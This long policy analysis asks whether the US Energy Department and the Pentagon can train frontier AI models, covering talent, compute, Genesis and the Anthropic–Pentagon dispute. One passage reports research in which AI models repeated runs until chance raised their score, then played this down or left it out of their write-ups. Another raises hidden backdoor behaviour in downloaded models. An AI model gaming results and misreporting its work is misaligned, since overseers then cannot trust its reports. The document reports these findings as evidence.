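Hiring is also slow. US agencies take about 100 days on average to fill a post. A top-secret clearance took about eight months in early 2025, and normally only US citizens can get one. The citizenship requirement excludes many of the best candidates. The think tank MacroPolo found that among leading AI researchers at US institutions in 2022, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Some of those who studied in China have since become US citizens, but many have not. Since 2025, US law has also kept most Chinese and Russian citizens out of the non-public areas of the nuclear weapons laboratories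 unless the energy secretary grants a waiver. El Capitan, the US government's best machine for a large training run, is at one of those laboratories.

A ministry could reduce this problem by dividing the work. Pre-training on public text needs no clearance, so a mixed team could do it on an open site, and a smaller cleared team could add secret material later.

Contractor-run laboratories can get around the pay cap because their scientists work for the contractor, not the civil service. The government still limits how much of one person's pay it will reimburse ($671,000 in 2025), but agencies can make exceptions for scientists. The Federation of American Scientists wants the Commerce Department to set up such a laboratory for AI. Recent laboratories of this kind took about 18 months to set up, so an energy department would do better to use one it already has.

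That proposal's budget is modest. For the larger version, the Federation of American Scientists cites the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and $130 million a year, or about $186,000 per person, including computers and offices. That would suit the model-testing laboratory the federation has in mind, but not one that competes for frontier researchers.

Some researchers accept lower pay. The federation notes that senior people have been leaving companies for universities so they can choose their own problems and publish. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI while advertising salaries of up to about £145,000. A secret weapons laboratory can offer a sense of mission but little freedom to publish.

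### What papers leave out

In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser. Journals had published the design, but he found no team that had built a working laser from written instructions alone. Every team that succeeded had spent time with someone who already had one. The papers left out details that their authors had not realised were important.

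AI developers also leave things out on purpose. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no model size, hardware, training method or account of the data, citing competition and safety. Even open papers usually describe the training method that worked and omit the dozens that didn't. The engineers' logbook that Meta published for its OPT model in 2022 shows what is normally missing. The team restarted the run by hand at least 35 times in two months, and sometimes lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) when the loss suddenly rose. Knowing when to intervene saves weeks of machine time, and people mostly learn it through experience.

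A team without that knowledge has to get it by experiment. The amounts behind Denain and Wu's estimates show how much of a research budget that can take up:

| Company and period | Research compute | Final runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | about $480 million | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | about $27 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | about $32 million | 22.6% |

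OpenAI therefore spent more than $4 billion on work that it never released as a finished model. The final runs' shares would be somewhat higher if measured in arithmetic operations instead of dollars, because chips are idle more often during experiments than during a well-prepared final run. Z.ai's share may be too high because its published research spending leaves out some equipment it owns.

The two Chinese companies are more encouraging for a ministry. MiniMax spent less than a third as much on all its research computing as OpenAI spent on final runs alone, and still produced usable, though not leading, models. Followers can save money by reading papers, hiring people who know the answers, or copying a rival's outputs. Knowing that a method works also helps, because the team then knows where to look.

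### Data that states have and lack

Governments hold much data that no company can buy, including intelligence reports, satellite images, tax and health records, and the results of nuclear tests. Little of it would help a model to write, reason or program. Intelligence reports could make a model more useful to analysts, but a model can repeat what it has learned, so officials would have to classify the weights as highly as the most secret document in the training data. Someone cleared for one programme might also extract facts about another. It is usually safer to leave such documents out of training and let the model search only those the user is cleared to read.

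Privacy law generally restricts tax and health records to the purpose for which an agency collected them. Scientific data is easier to use, but much of it is already public. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, on a public archive that scientists had been filling since 1971. The archive was essential, but because anyone could use it, it gave no government a lead over the company.

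Companies have three kinds of data that states mostly lack. One comes from millions of customers, whose daily use shows where the companies' models fail. Apertus's developers had no such data for the model's first year.

Companies also pay for text. News Corp's agreement with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books. A government has an advantage because it can change the law. Japan has broadly allowed developers to train on copyrighted works since 2019. A national library also receives a copy of nearly everything its country publishes, though training on the collection may require a new law.

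The third kind is the tasks and graders for post-training, which developers call environments. In 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them within a year. Many come from specialist suppliers, so a ministry could buy some. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that American firms were helping to supply training data for Chinese models. National laboratories could also build their own environments. Their simulation programs can automatically check a proposed material or reactor part, and few companies have programs as good.

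### The Soviet copy of IBM's System/360

IBM announced System/360 in 1964, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. Soviet computers mostly couldn't share software with each other. In January 1967 a Soviet commission recommended adopting IBM's architecture, mainly to use IBM's programs. The Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*, by one of the project's chief designers, describes the resulting effort by six countries, which involved 20,000 scientists and engineers and 300,000 other workers at 70 plants. The first machine in the Ryad series passed its tests in 1971.

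The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973) judged the idea sound but the programme three years late. Soviet industry was not yet mass-producing integrated circuits or the layered circuit boards that connect them, and it was still developing magnetic disks. Moscow had apparently hoped to build 3,000 to 5,000 Ryads a year by 1975, but the analysts expected a few hundred. A mid-sized Ryad cost about $1.2 million at the official exchange rate, against $250,000 for a comparable IBM machine. The Soviets may have secretly obtained IBM computers, but the analysts thought inspecting them did nothing to speed the move from laboratory to mass production.

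In one case described in the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), the Soviet Union bought a complete factory for plated-wire memory from a Japanese company. The company handed it over in December 1976 and stopped making such memory itself that year. The plant could produce 120 million bits a year, but it produced fewer than eight million in its first 18 months because Soviet metals were not pure enough.

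By the same account, the first and second generations of Ryads both reached customers seven to eight years after the IBM machines they copied. Allowing for quality and quantity added about four years to the lag. The programme had not narrowed the gap, and the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980) partly explains why. The Soviet bloc had to stay compatible with IBM's designs to keep using IBM's software, so each new generation started from something IBM had already shipped.

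Copying only partly explains the lag. Soviet designers also trailed in parts they didn't copy, and a home-grown series would have needed the same circuits that were unavailable and had far less software. One Soviet academician told officials in 1969 that the country's stock of programs was about where America's had been in 1960. Secrecy made things worse because teams unknowingly repeated each other's work. The designers also let military inspectors supervise development, which raised costs and slowed testing, although the defence ministry eventually bought no more than a fifth of the machines. A national AI project run by a defence body could easily repeat this mistake.

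### xAI, DeepSeek and Amazon

Three recent latecomers caught up much faster than the Soviet Union did, though not equally far.

| Developer | Start | Strong model | Money | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | July 2023 | Grok 3, February 2025 | about $12 billion raised in 2024 | founders from DeepMind, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and the University of Toronto |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | V3 and R1, December 2024 and January 2025 | a hedge fund that already owned about 10,000 Nvidia chips | about 200, mostly trained in China |
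| Amazon | April 2023 (first Titan models) | Ergo, December 2026 | over $100 billion of capital spending in 2025, mostly on cloud services | its own staff, plus hires from the start-ups Adept and Covariant |

Elon Musk's xAI began with twelve people, most of whom had worked on large models elsewhere. It set up its first 100,000 chips in Memphis in 122 days, and Grok 3 was among the best models in the world when it came out, 19 months after Musk announced the company. A government could find $12 billion, but it would struggle to hire a similar founding team, or to get a building, power and chips in four months under normal purchasing and planning rules.

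xAI caught up once but did not stay at the front. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took the top four places in Artificial Analysis's November ranking. xAI now belongs to Musk's SpaceX. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, SpaceX rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google.

DeepSeek is a better model for a state because it did not depend on buying stars. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, hired mainly recent graduates of Chinese universities, and a study at Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of its researchers had never studied or worked outside China. V3 used 37 billion weights for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the usual formula it took

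6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is half the total for Apertus, which came out eight months later. Apertus scored 70 on the MMLU knowledge test, while DeepSeek reported 88.5. The comparison is the clearest evidence I can think of that skill matters as much as hardware.

DeepSeek reported in its V3 paper that training the model cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. The hedge fund behind DeepSeek had also been running large clusters for years, so the young staff joined an organisation that already knew how to do this. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on ChatGPT's answers. DeepSeek later said that its web data contained many such answers but that it had not collected them deliberately.

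Amazon had more money than either, along with its own chips and data centres, but took the longest. In 2024 it hired the founders and some of the staff of Adept and Covariant. One of them, the Berkeley professor Pieter Abbeel, took charge of its frontier model research in December 2025. A single executive, Peter DeSantis, now runs both models and chips (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). Amazon released Ergo a year after that reorganisation, and it still trails the best closed models. An energy department is more like Amazon than xAI, since it is also a large organisation with equipment and other duties.

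All three could buy Nvidia chips or make their own, and they started from free software and published research. The Soviet engineers had to create a component industry as well as a computer. A state that can get chips today is in a much better position than they were, but one cut off by export controls may not be.

### Starting from open weights

Instead of training a model, a ministry can download one. The lag of about three months that Raschka counted depends heavily on the task, as scores that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo show:

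| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Ergo (open) | GPT-6 Astra (closed) | Opus 5.5 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public software test (DeepSWE) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 71.2 | 71.3 |
| Private tasks from Amazon's businesses | 58.6 | 65.4 | 80.8 | 85.3 |
| Scientific computing (Terminal-Bench Science) | 35.7 | 21.3 | 67.9 | 61.2 |

The open models lead on the public software test but trail by 15 points or more on Amazon's private tasks. Developers can prepare for a public test, so the private tasks are probably better evidence, although they may favour Amazon's own model over Kimi. The last row is the most worrying for an energy department, because the best open model scores about half as much as the best closed one.

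The ministry then adds its own delay. Suppose it takes six months to adapt a model and approve it for secret networks, and replaces it once a year. A model that was three months behind on release is nine months behind when staff first use it and 21 months behind just before its replacement arrives. Faster approval would therefore help more than a slightly better starting model. As with Ryad, though on a shorter timescale, the follower can't start until the leader has finished.

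China's lead in open models adds a security problem. The House Homeland Security Committee reported on 20 November 2026 that Chinese open-weight models were already in wide use across the American economy and that nobody could easily track them. Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor used them for customer service, programming and stock-taking (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Cursor also built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi. The committee compared the models to Huawei equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and later needed billions of dollars to remove.

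The committee's most serious finding for a defence ministry is that these models may behave differently from others in ways that ordinary tests miss. Some of its evidence is in a classified annex, so outsiders can't judge how strong the case is. The comparison with Huawei is also imperfect, because a downloaded model on a sealed network can't send data out. The model could still contain hidden behaviour, such as writing insecure code when a prompt mentions a certain subject.

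The committee also found that the United States had no competitive open model at the price and performance buyers wanted, and urged the country to build one. Amazon released Ergo eleven days later, so a US agency that won't use Kimi now has a reasonable American substitute for office work and programming, though a weaker one for science.

### Training on another model's answers

Distillation can save a lot of work. A 32-billion-weight Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on about 800,000 examples, mostly written by R1, solved 72.6% of the problems on the 2024 AIME mathematics test. A Qwen model of the same size trained directly with reinforcement learning solved only 47%.

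Distillation works less well as a way to acquire general ability. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's, but the models had mostly learned its style, and tests of factual knowledge showed little improvement. Distillation needs a strong base model, and it can't start until the teacher model exists.

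The legal position also matters more to a ministry than to a start-up. The leading American companies forbid customers, in their terms, to build competing models from their models' outputs, and hide most of the raw reasoning, which is the most useful part to copy. In July 2026 the White House science director said that Moonshot, Kimi's developer, may have run a covert platform to distil American models on a large scale, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026). The US government could hardly do the same to its own suppliers. It could instead pay for a licence, or distil open models such as R1, whose licence expressly allows it.

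### AI in place of staff

If models could do AI research, a ministry could rent them instead of hiring researchers. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested this in October. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of GPU time each, without internet access, and asked each to invent a post-training method that beat a strong existing one. They compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen.

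Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% before correcting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, then played this down or left it out in their write-ups. A ministry without enough experts would struggle to notice this.

Newer models that already knew the human method did better but still fell short of it. This is worse for a latecomer than the failure to invent, because a latecomer mostly needs to carry out methods that others have found. However, this is only one task, and Owen and Bye stress how quickly the models are improving. Prime Intellect got a similar result when agents competed to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the other models, but no agent found a fundamentally new method.

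The companies report more success in their own laboratories. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol post-train a smaller model, Luna, from fairly loose instructions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. Anthropic said in June that people made less than 10% of the decisions about research direction. These agents work in organisations with tested code, good graders and experts who can spot a bad result. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, from 30 November, says people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

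Agents are also expensive. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who use the most tokens each use more than $7,000 worth a day at list prices. Over 230 working days this comes to $1.6 million, about eight times the US federal salary cap. OpenAI pays only its own computing costs, while a ministry would pay the list price or run an open model on its own chips. The ministry would also need the vendor's permission to use a closed model to develop a competitor. For now, a ministry would still have to hire a good team, which agents can make much more productive.

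## What US energy and defence agencies have built, bought and borrowed

By December 2026 no US agency had trained a frontier model with its own staff. The Energy Department and the Pentagon rely on companies' models, and companies also do most of the work on the new models the departments are sponsoring. The table sorts the main programmes into the four degrees of state capability: training a model with government staff, paying a contractor to train one, adapting open weights, and hosting a vendor's closed weights.

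| Programme | What it is | Degree of state capability |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis-Science-1 | a science model that the company Arcee is training with help from Energy Department scientists | closest to contracted training |
| Reflection AI's models | open models that the national laboratories can customise | adapting open weights |
| NIPRGPT and CamoGPT | chat tools that the Air Force and the Army set up themselves | adapting open weights |
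| OpenAI's model at Los Alamos | a commercial model on a weapons laboratory's supercomputer | hosting closed weights |
| Maven and other classified systems | military software that ran on Claude and now uses its rivals | hosting closed weights |
| GenAI.mil | the Pentagon's chat portal for unclassified work | hosting closed weights, in approved commercial clouds |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure and AI Arsenal | budget requests for military data centres and chips | none yet, since they would buy only machines |

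Argonne National Laboratory has trained small language models in-house, in a project called AuroraGPT, but no agency has itself trained a model close to the size of a commercial one.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The Energy Department leads it under Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, and aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within ten years. The order called for AI models trained on federal scientific data and for agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of research, but not for a general-purpose model to compete with ChatGPT or Claude.

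The main product is the American Science and Security Platform, which connects supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and datasets, according to the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025). It will include the new machines planned for Oak Ridge and Argonne. Gil said in November 2026 that making old datasets usable by AI still takes a huge effort.

The programme has grown quickly on paper. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reports that about 15 federal agencies have joined and that its consortium of outside organisations has grown from about 40 members in July to about 70. The sums attached to the programme are of very different kinds:

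| Source of money | Amount | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies | over $5 billion | committed |
| Companies | about $2.5 billion | committed, in computing, model access and similar help |
| White House request for the department's AI and quantum office | $1.2 billion | both chambers of Congress refused it |
| Senate committee's draft for Genesis work in three offices | up to about $468 million | not yet law |
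| Competition for research teams | $293 million | 278 awards announced in the summer |

Company contributions totalled about $800 million in July. By October they had reached $2.4 billion from 11 partners, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026). Most of this is probably worth less to the department than the same amount in cash, because a company can value its own products at list price and the department can't use OpenAI credits to hire a training team. The companies also benefit when thousands of scientists get used to their products.

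The 278 research awards are small, averaging about $1 million each, which pays for a few researchers for a year or two. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) counts 297 projects in the first year. Even if the department had spent the whole $293 million on renting chips for one model, at $2 per chip-hour, the money would have covered only about one and a half training runs of 10^26 FLOP, with nothing left for staff or experiments.

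### The budget and the complaint about diverted funds

Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by late November, and a stopgap law was keeping the department at 2026 funding levels until 11 December. The Senate draft's $468 million is about two-fifths of what the White House requested, although the figures are not strictly comparable because the request was for one office and the draft covers three. The draft amount is also less than the government paid for El Capitan. Gil told Wilkinson that funding limits the programme and that it can't reach its intended scale unless Congress adopts the mission as its own.

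Some scientists complain that Genesis has taken money from other research. Gil disputed such reports in an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. The early spending gives the critics some support. In December 2025 the department announced $320 million of AI investments under the Genesis name, including $79 million for SciDAC, a scientific simulation programme that dates from 2001, and $16 million for DIII-D, a fusion experiment running in San Diego since the 1980s. The executive order also came with no new money and told the energy secretary to identify computing resources the government already had.

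Relabelling an existing programme takes no money from it, so physicists lose out only if an office moves money from ordinary grants into a competition that favours AI. The totals for Genesis mix new work with old, so checking this would require comparing each office's grants before and after the order. But with overall funding held at 2026 levels, any expansion has to come largely from existing budgets or from partners.

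### Genesis-Science-1

Genesis-Science-1, which the Energy Department announced with Arcee on 22 July 2026, is the closest the department has come to making a large language model. Arcee is a small American company that used to adapt other developers' open models and began training its own from scratch about a year before the announcement. According to Arcee's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026), the company secured the computing, trains and post-trains the model, and builds the software around it, while the department's scientists decide which problems matter, supply data and practice environments, and test whether the model's work is sound.

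The model is supposed to handle messy problems in scientific computing, such as old code, simulations that stop halfway and inconsistent logs. The scores Amazon published with Ergo showed that open models are weak at this. People will still decide anything that affects safety, security, publication or the amount of computing used.

Arcee describes Genesis-Science-1 as a "trillion-parameter-class" model, which sounds closer to the frontier than it may be. Arcee's Trinity Large has 400 billion weights but uses only some of them for each token, which keeps its training compute down, and the new model will probably do the same. Suppose Genesis-Science-1 has a trillion weights, uses the same share of them as SK Telecom's A.X K1 (about 6.4%) and learns from 15 trillion tokens, as Apertus did. Its training would take

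6 × 6.4 × 10^10 × 1.5 × 10^13 ≈ 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP

That is slightly less than Apertus used and about a seventieth of what the largest runs of 2025 used. The actual figure could be several times higher or lower.

If the estimate is roughly right, the department already owns enough hardware for the run. At 30% utilisation, El Capitan would need about five days and Lux a little over three weeks. Yet Arcee had to find the computing power. The department is probably shorter of spare machine time and people who have trained such a model than of chips.

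The Department of Energy (2026) set up a website where universities, laboratories and companies could offer material. Groups offering scientific text and code had to apply by 14 August and, if selected, deliver by 28 August. In those two weeks the department had to put each offer through a five-stage review, including checks of its scientific value and the rights to the data. With so little time, only groups with a dataset ready to hand over could realistically take part. The deadlines for practice tasks and graders were 25 August and 14 September. The department expects new rounds every three months, so later contributions are more likely to help the next model.

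Arcee promised to release the weights and a technical report by the end of 2026. No release had been reported by early December.

The arrangement resembles a contract to train a model, but the announcement gives no price, and the contractor brings its own computing. If Arcee trains the base model itself, it could call the result a domestic model built from scratch by Korea's standard. The Energy Department could not claim to have built the model from scratch, because the base will come from Arcee's next generation of Trinity models. The department still gets more than a customer of a closed model would, because each laboratory can keep a version unchanged for years and retrain it for its own field. The department's scientists also gain practice building tasks and graders, a skill the government mostly lacks. The department would still depend on Arcee or another firm for a successor.

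### Reflection AI

The department has a second supplier of open models, the American start-up Reflection AI. In May 2026 the department made it the "AI model provider" to its 17 national laboratories, as reported in Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission*. Reflection gives the laboratories models to customise with their own data. It can use the department's computers for Genesis research projects, whereas the developer of Genesis-Science-1 finds its own.

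At the time, Reflection had not publicly released a frontier open-weight model, though it planned to do so later in the year. The department was therefore choosing a supplier partly on its promise. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, Reflection still had not released such a model in November.

Reflection's chief executive, Misha Laskin, told Axios that scientists can't make discoveries with a closed model because they need to take it apart, as a rocket engineer would an engine. That overstates the case, because a chemist can test a compound that a closed model suggests without knowing how the model came up with it. Laskin is right that open weights make research easier to repeat, since a vendor can withdraw or change a closed model during a study. The department uses both kinds, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also contribute to Genesis.

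### A closed model at Los Alamos

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Scientists at the three nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia) share the machine, which Los Alamos later moved to a classified network. The government fully hosts the model, since the weights are stored on a government computer.

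A state needs much less hardware to run a model than to train one. Venado, for example, has 2,560 Grace Hopper chips, the same kind that Alps uses. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take it about four years, but it can run a finished model to answer scientists' questions straight away.

### The dispute over Claude

The Pentagon has had the most trouble with hosted models. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with it in July 2025. Military analysts used Claude on classified networks through Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for sorting and analysing intelligence.

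Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 27 February to accept, and Anthropic refused on 26 February.

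About an hour before the deadline, President Trump told the whole federal government to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk and declared that no military contractor could do business with it, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026).

Within hours OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks. According to Scientific American, OpenAI initially accepted the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use and added limits on surveillance after a backlash, but OpenAI says it sought protections similar to Anthropic's from the start. OpenAI amended the agreement, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).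 Since the Pentagon accepted some limits from OpenAI, its quarrel with Anthropic was probably about who had the final say as well as the limits themselves.

### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 2 September. The Pentagon had relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

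On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had punished the company without first giving it a hearing. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that under her order the Pentagon may drop Claude because it dislikes the terms, but may not order other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic or stop contractors from doing unrelated business with it.

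The other case concerned a 2018 law that lets an agency exclude a supplier to protect its computer systems. Congress passed it amid concern about foreign companies such as Kaspersky and Huawei. The law defines the risk as the chance that "any person" may sabotage a product, secretly extract data or "otherwise manipulate" how it works. An agency must also find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

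On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority reasoned that the Pentagon couldn't be sure Claude would work when needed. Anthropic trains restrictions into the model, and these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a current overseas operation. The majority concluded that the Pentagon hadn't punished Anthropic for its speech, because it had acted over a contract term the company refused.

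The main legal question is whether a company that openly restricts its product is the kind of threat Congress had in mind. In a petition to the full appeals court on 13 October, Anthropic argued that the majority's reading would give the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over any contractor, without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) summarises the petition. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. There was no sign of a decision by early December.

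Neither court would make the military use Claude, so the outcome affects Anthropic and other contractors more than the Pentagon's choice of models. The wider ban has also weakened. In October the White House named Anthropic among the companies contributing to the Genesis Mission, so one department was accepting the company's help while another treated it as a security risk.

### Replacing Claude

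The Pentagon took seven months to remove Claude. In mid-March its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic products then in use for operations in Iran. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the move was about 90% complete and that Maven had switched months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October the BBC learned that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. The work ran past its deadline because Claude was built into so many systems, according to 정 (2026), *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*.

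Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than either. He gave no test results, and he had a strong incentive to describe the change as a success because he had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic.

He said that relying on a single model was a mistake, and would have been one even without the dispute, because the leading model changes so often. The Pentagon's remedy is to buy from several vendors. This protects it if one company withdraws or falls behind, but less so if several insist on similar limits. Competition between companies let the Pentagon replace Claude without training a model itself.

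The case also shows that a vendor's model will still refuse whatever it was trained to refuse, even when it runs on a government's own network. To change that, the government needs either the vendor's cooperation or the right and the skill to retrain the model itself.

### Reports that the Pentagon was building its own models

There is no public evidence that the Pentagon trained a large model of its own in 2026. Several news reports that March, drawing on an interview with Stanley, gave the impression that it was building its own language models to replace Claude. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) says that the Pentagon was working "to develop alternatives", but Stanley spoke of "actively pursuing multiple LLMs" and of installing a different one. He could have meant commercial models, and the models that followed came from OpenAI,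 xAI and Google.

The clearest example of AI the Pentagon has deployed is GenAI.mil, a portal for more than three million service members, civilian staff and contractors. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Officials had planned to add Claude, but the dispute ended that plan. ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). All three are approved for sensitive unclassified data, while classified systems use separate versions.

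Staff who use a frontier model through GenAI.mil don't get all of its capabilities. One official told Vincent that work which took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude account. The official could not build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to an inbox or other software. The times are one person's estimate, but the missing features would slow anyone down. Better connections to military software might help these users more than a better model would.

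The armed services had earlier built chat tools themselves. The Air Force Research Laboratory opened NIPRGPT in June 2024 as an experiment on the unclassified network, and the Army developed CamoGPT. Both used publicly available models. The services wrote the surrounding software but did not train a large model from scratch. The Air Force closed NIPRGPT at the end of 2025, just after GenAI.mil opened. The tools gave the services early experience and some independence from vendors, but their small in-house teams struggled to compete with companies that improve their products every few weeks.

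### The request for military computing

The Pentagon has asked for far more money for machines than the Energy Department has for Genesis. The reported $4.2 billion request appears in the Defense-Wide volume of the P-1, which lists what the Pentagon wants to buy in the 2027 budget year. The line is called "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure", and Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* notes that it had no funding in either of the two previous years. The P-1 gives no breakdown of the sum and names no agency to run the programme. The entire sum also depends on a reconciliation bill, a special budget law outside the normal yearly spending process, so the money had not yet been secured.

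A larger plan, called the AI Arsenal initiative, would cost $29.5 billion. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes government-owned data centres, secure enough for highly classified work and filled with new GPUs and AI supercomputers. It is unclear whether the $4.2 billion is part of that sum.

Either amount could buy a lot of hardware. Colossus cost about $35,000 per chip, so $4.2 billion would buy 120,000 chips of the same generation. At 30% utilisation, those chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month, though the Pentagon would also have to pay for buildings and power. At Colossus's hardware cost of about $23 billion per 1,000 MW, $29.5 billion could equip a site as large as the leading companies' and leave about $6 billion towards the buildings. However, the Pentagon would spread the money over several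 sites.

The Pentagon has published plans for buildings and chips, but none for a team to train a model. If Congress pays for the data centres, the Pentagon will most likely use them first to run commercial models on its own hardware. That would make it less dependent on cloud companies, but OpenAI, Google and xAI would still decide how the models behave and when to release better ones.

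## A national AI project on the scale of Manhattan or Apollo

Some American writers propose or expect a national AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo, which would be much larger than even the $29.5 billion that the Pentagon wants for AI data centres. At the same share of today's economy, the Manhattan Project's peak year would cost more than $100 billion. The Energy Department compares its Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, but federal agencies have committed only a little over $5 billion to it.

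### Epoch AI's estimate

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) consider a project started by the US government that pools the private sector's AI chips and spends the same share of GDP as Manhattan (0.4%) or Apollo (0.8%) did at its peak. They conclude that it could complete a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, about 500 times the size of the largest run known when they wrote.

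They reached this figure in two ways. The first starts from money. Apollo's share of GDP is about $244 billion a year today. They assume that the project spends this for three years, that 80% goes on hardware, and that a dollar buys 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, which puts an H100 chip at about $45,000. A dollar buys 30% more speed each year, so the three budgets are worth 1 + 1.3 + 1.3² = 3.99 budgets at first-year prices:

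0.8 × 3.99 × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10^10 ≈ 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP/s

That equals about 17 million H100s. The run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 × 10^6 seconds, at 40% utilisation, and 8-bit arithmetic doubles the speed:

1.7 × 10^22 × 8.64 × 10^6 × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP

The second way starts from chip supply. If Nvidia's sales in the United States keep to their trend, the project could pool the equivalent of 27 million H100s. Berg and Ho say that these would deliver 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days, but with the same utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic the result is lower:

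2.7 × 10^7 × 10^15 × 8.64 × 10^6 × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP

Getting to 3 × 10^29 would take a utilisation of about 64%. The correction leaves their headline figure of 2 × 10^29 intact.

Companies were going to buy the 27 million chips anyway. Most of the estimate therefore describes what the United States could do by putting nearly all its AI chips under one organisation, and is little guide to what a new government laboratory could add. If the government instead bought 17 million chips on top of private demand, prices would rise, which the two mention but leave out of their estimate. They also calculate that pooling chips, without extra power or money, would give the largest project four to five times as much computing and bring progress forward by about a year.

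### Power and emergency law

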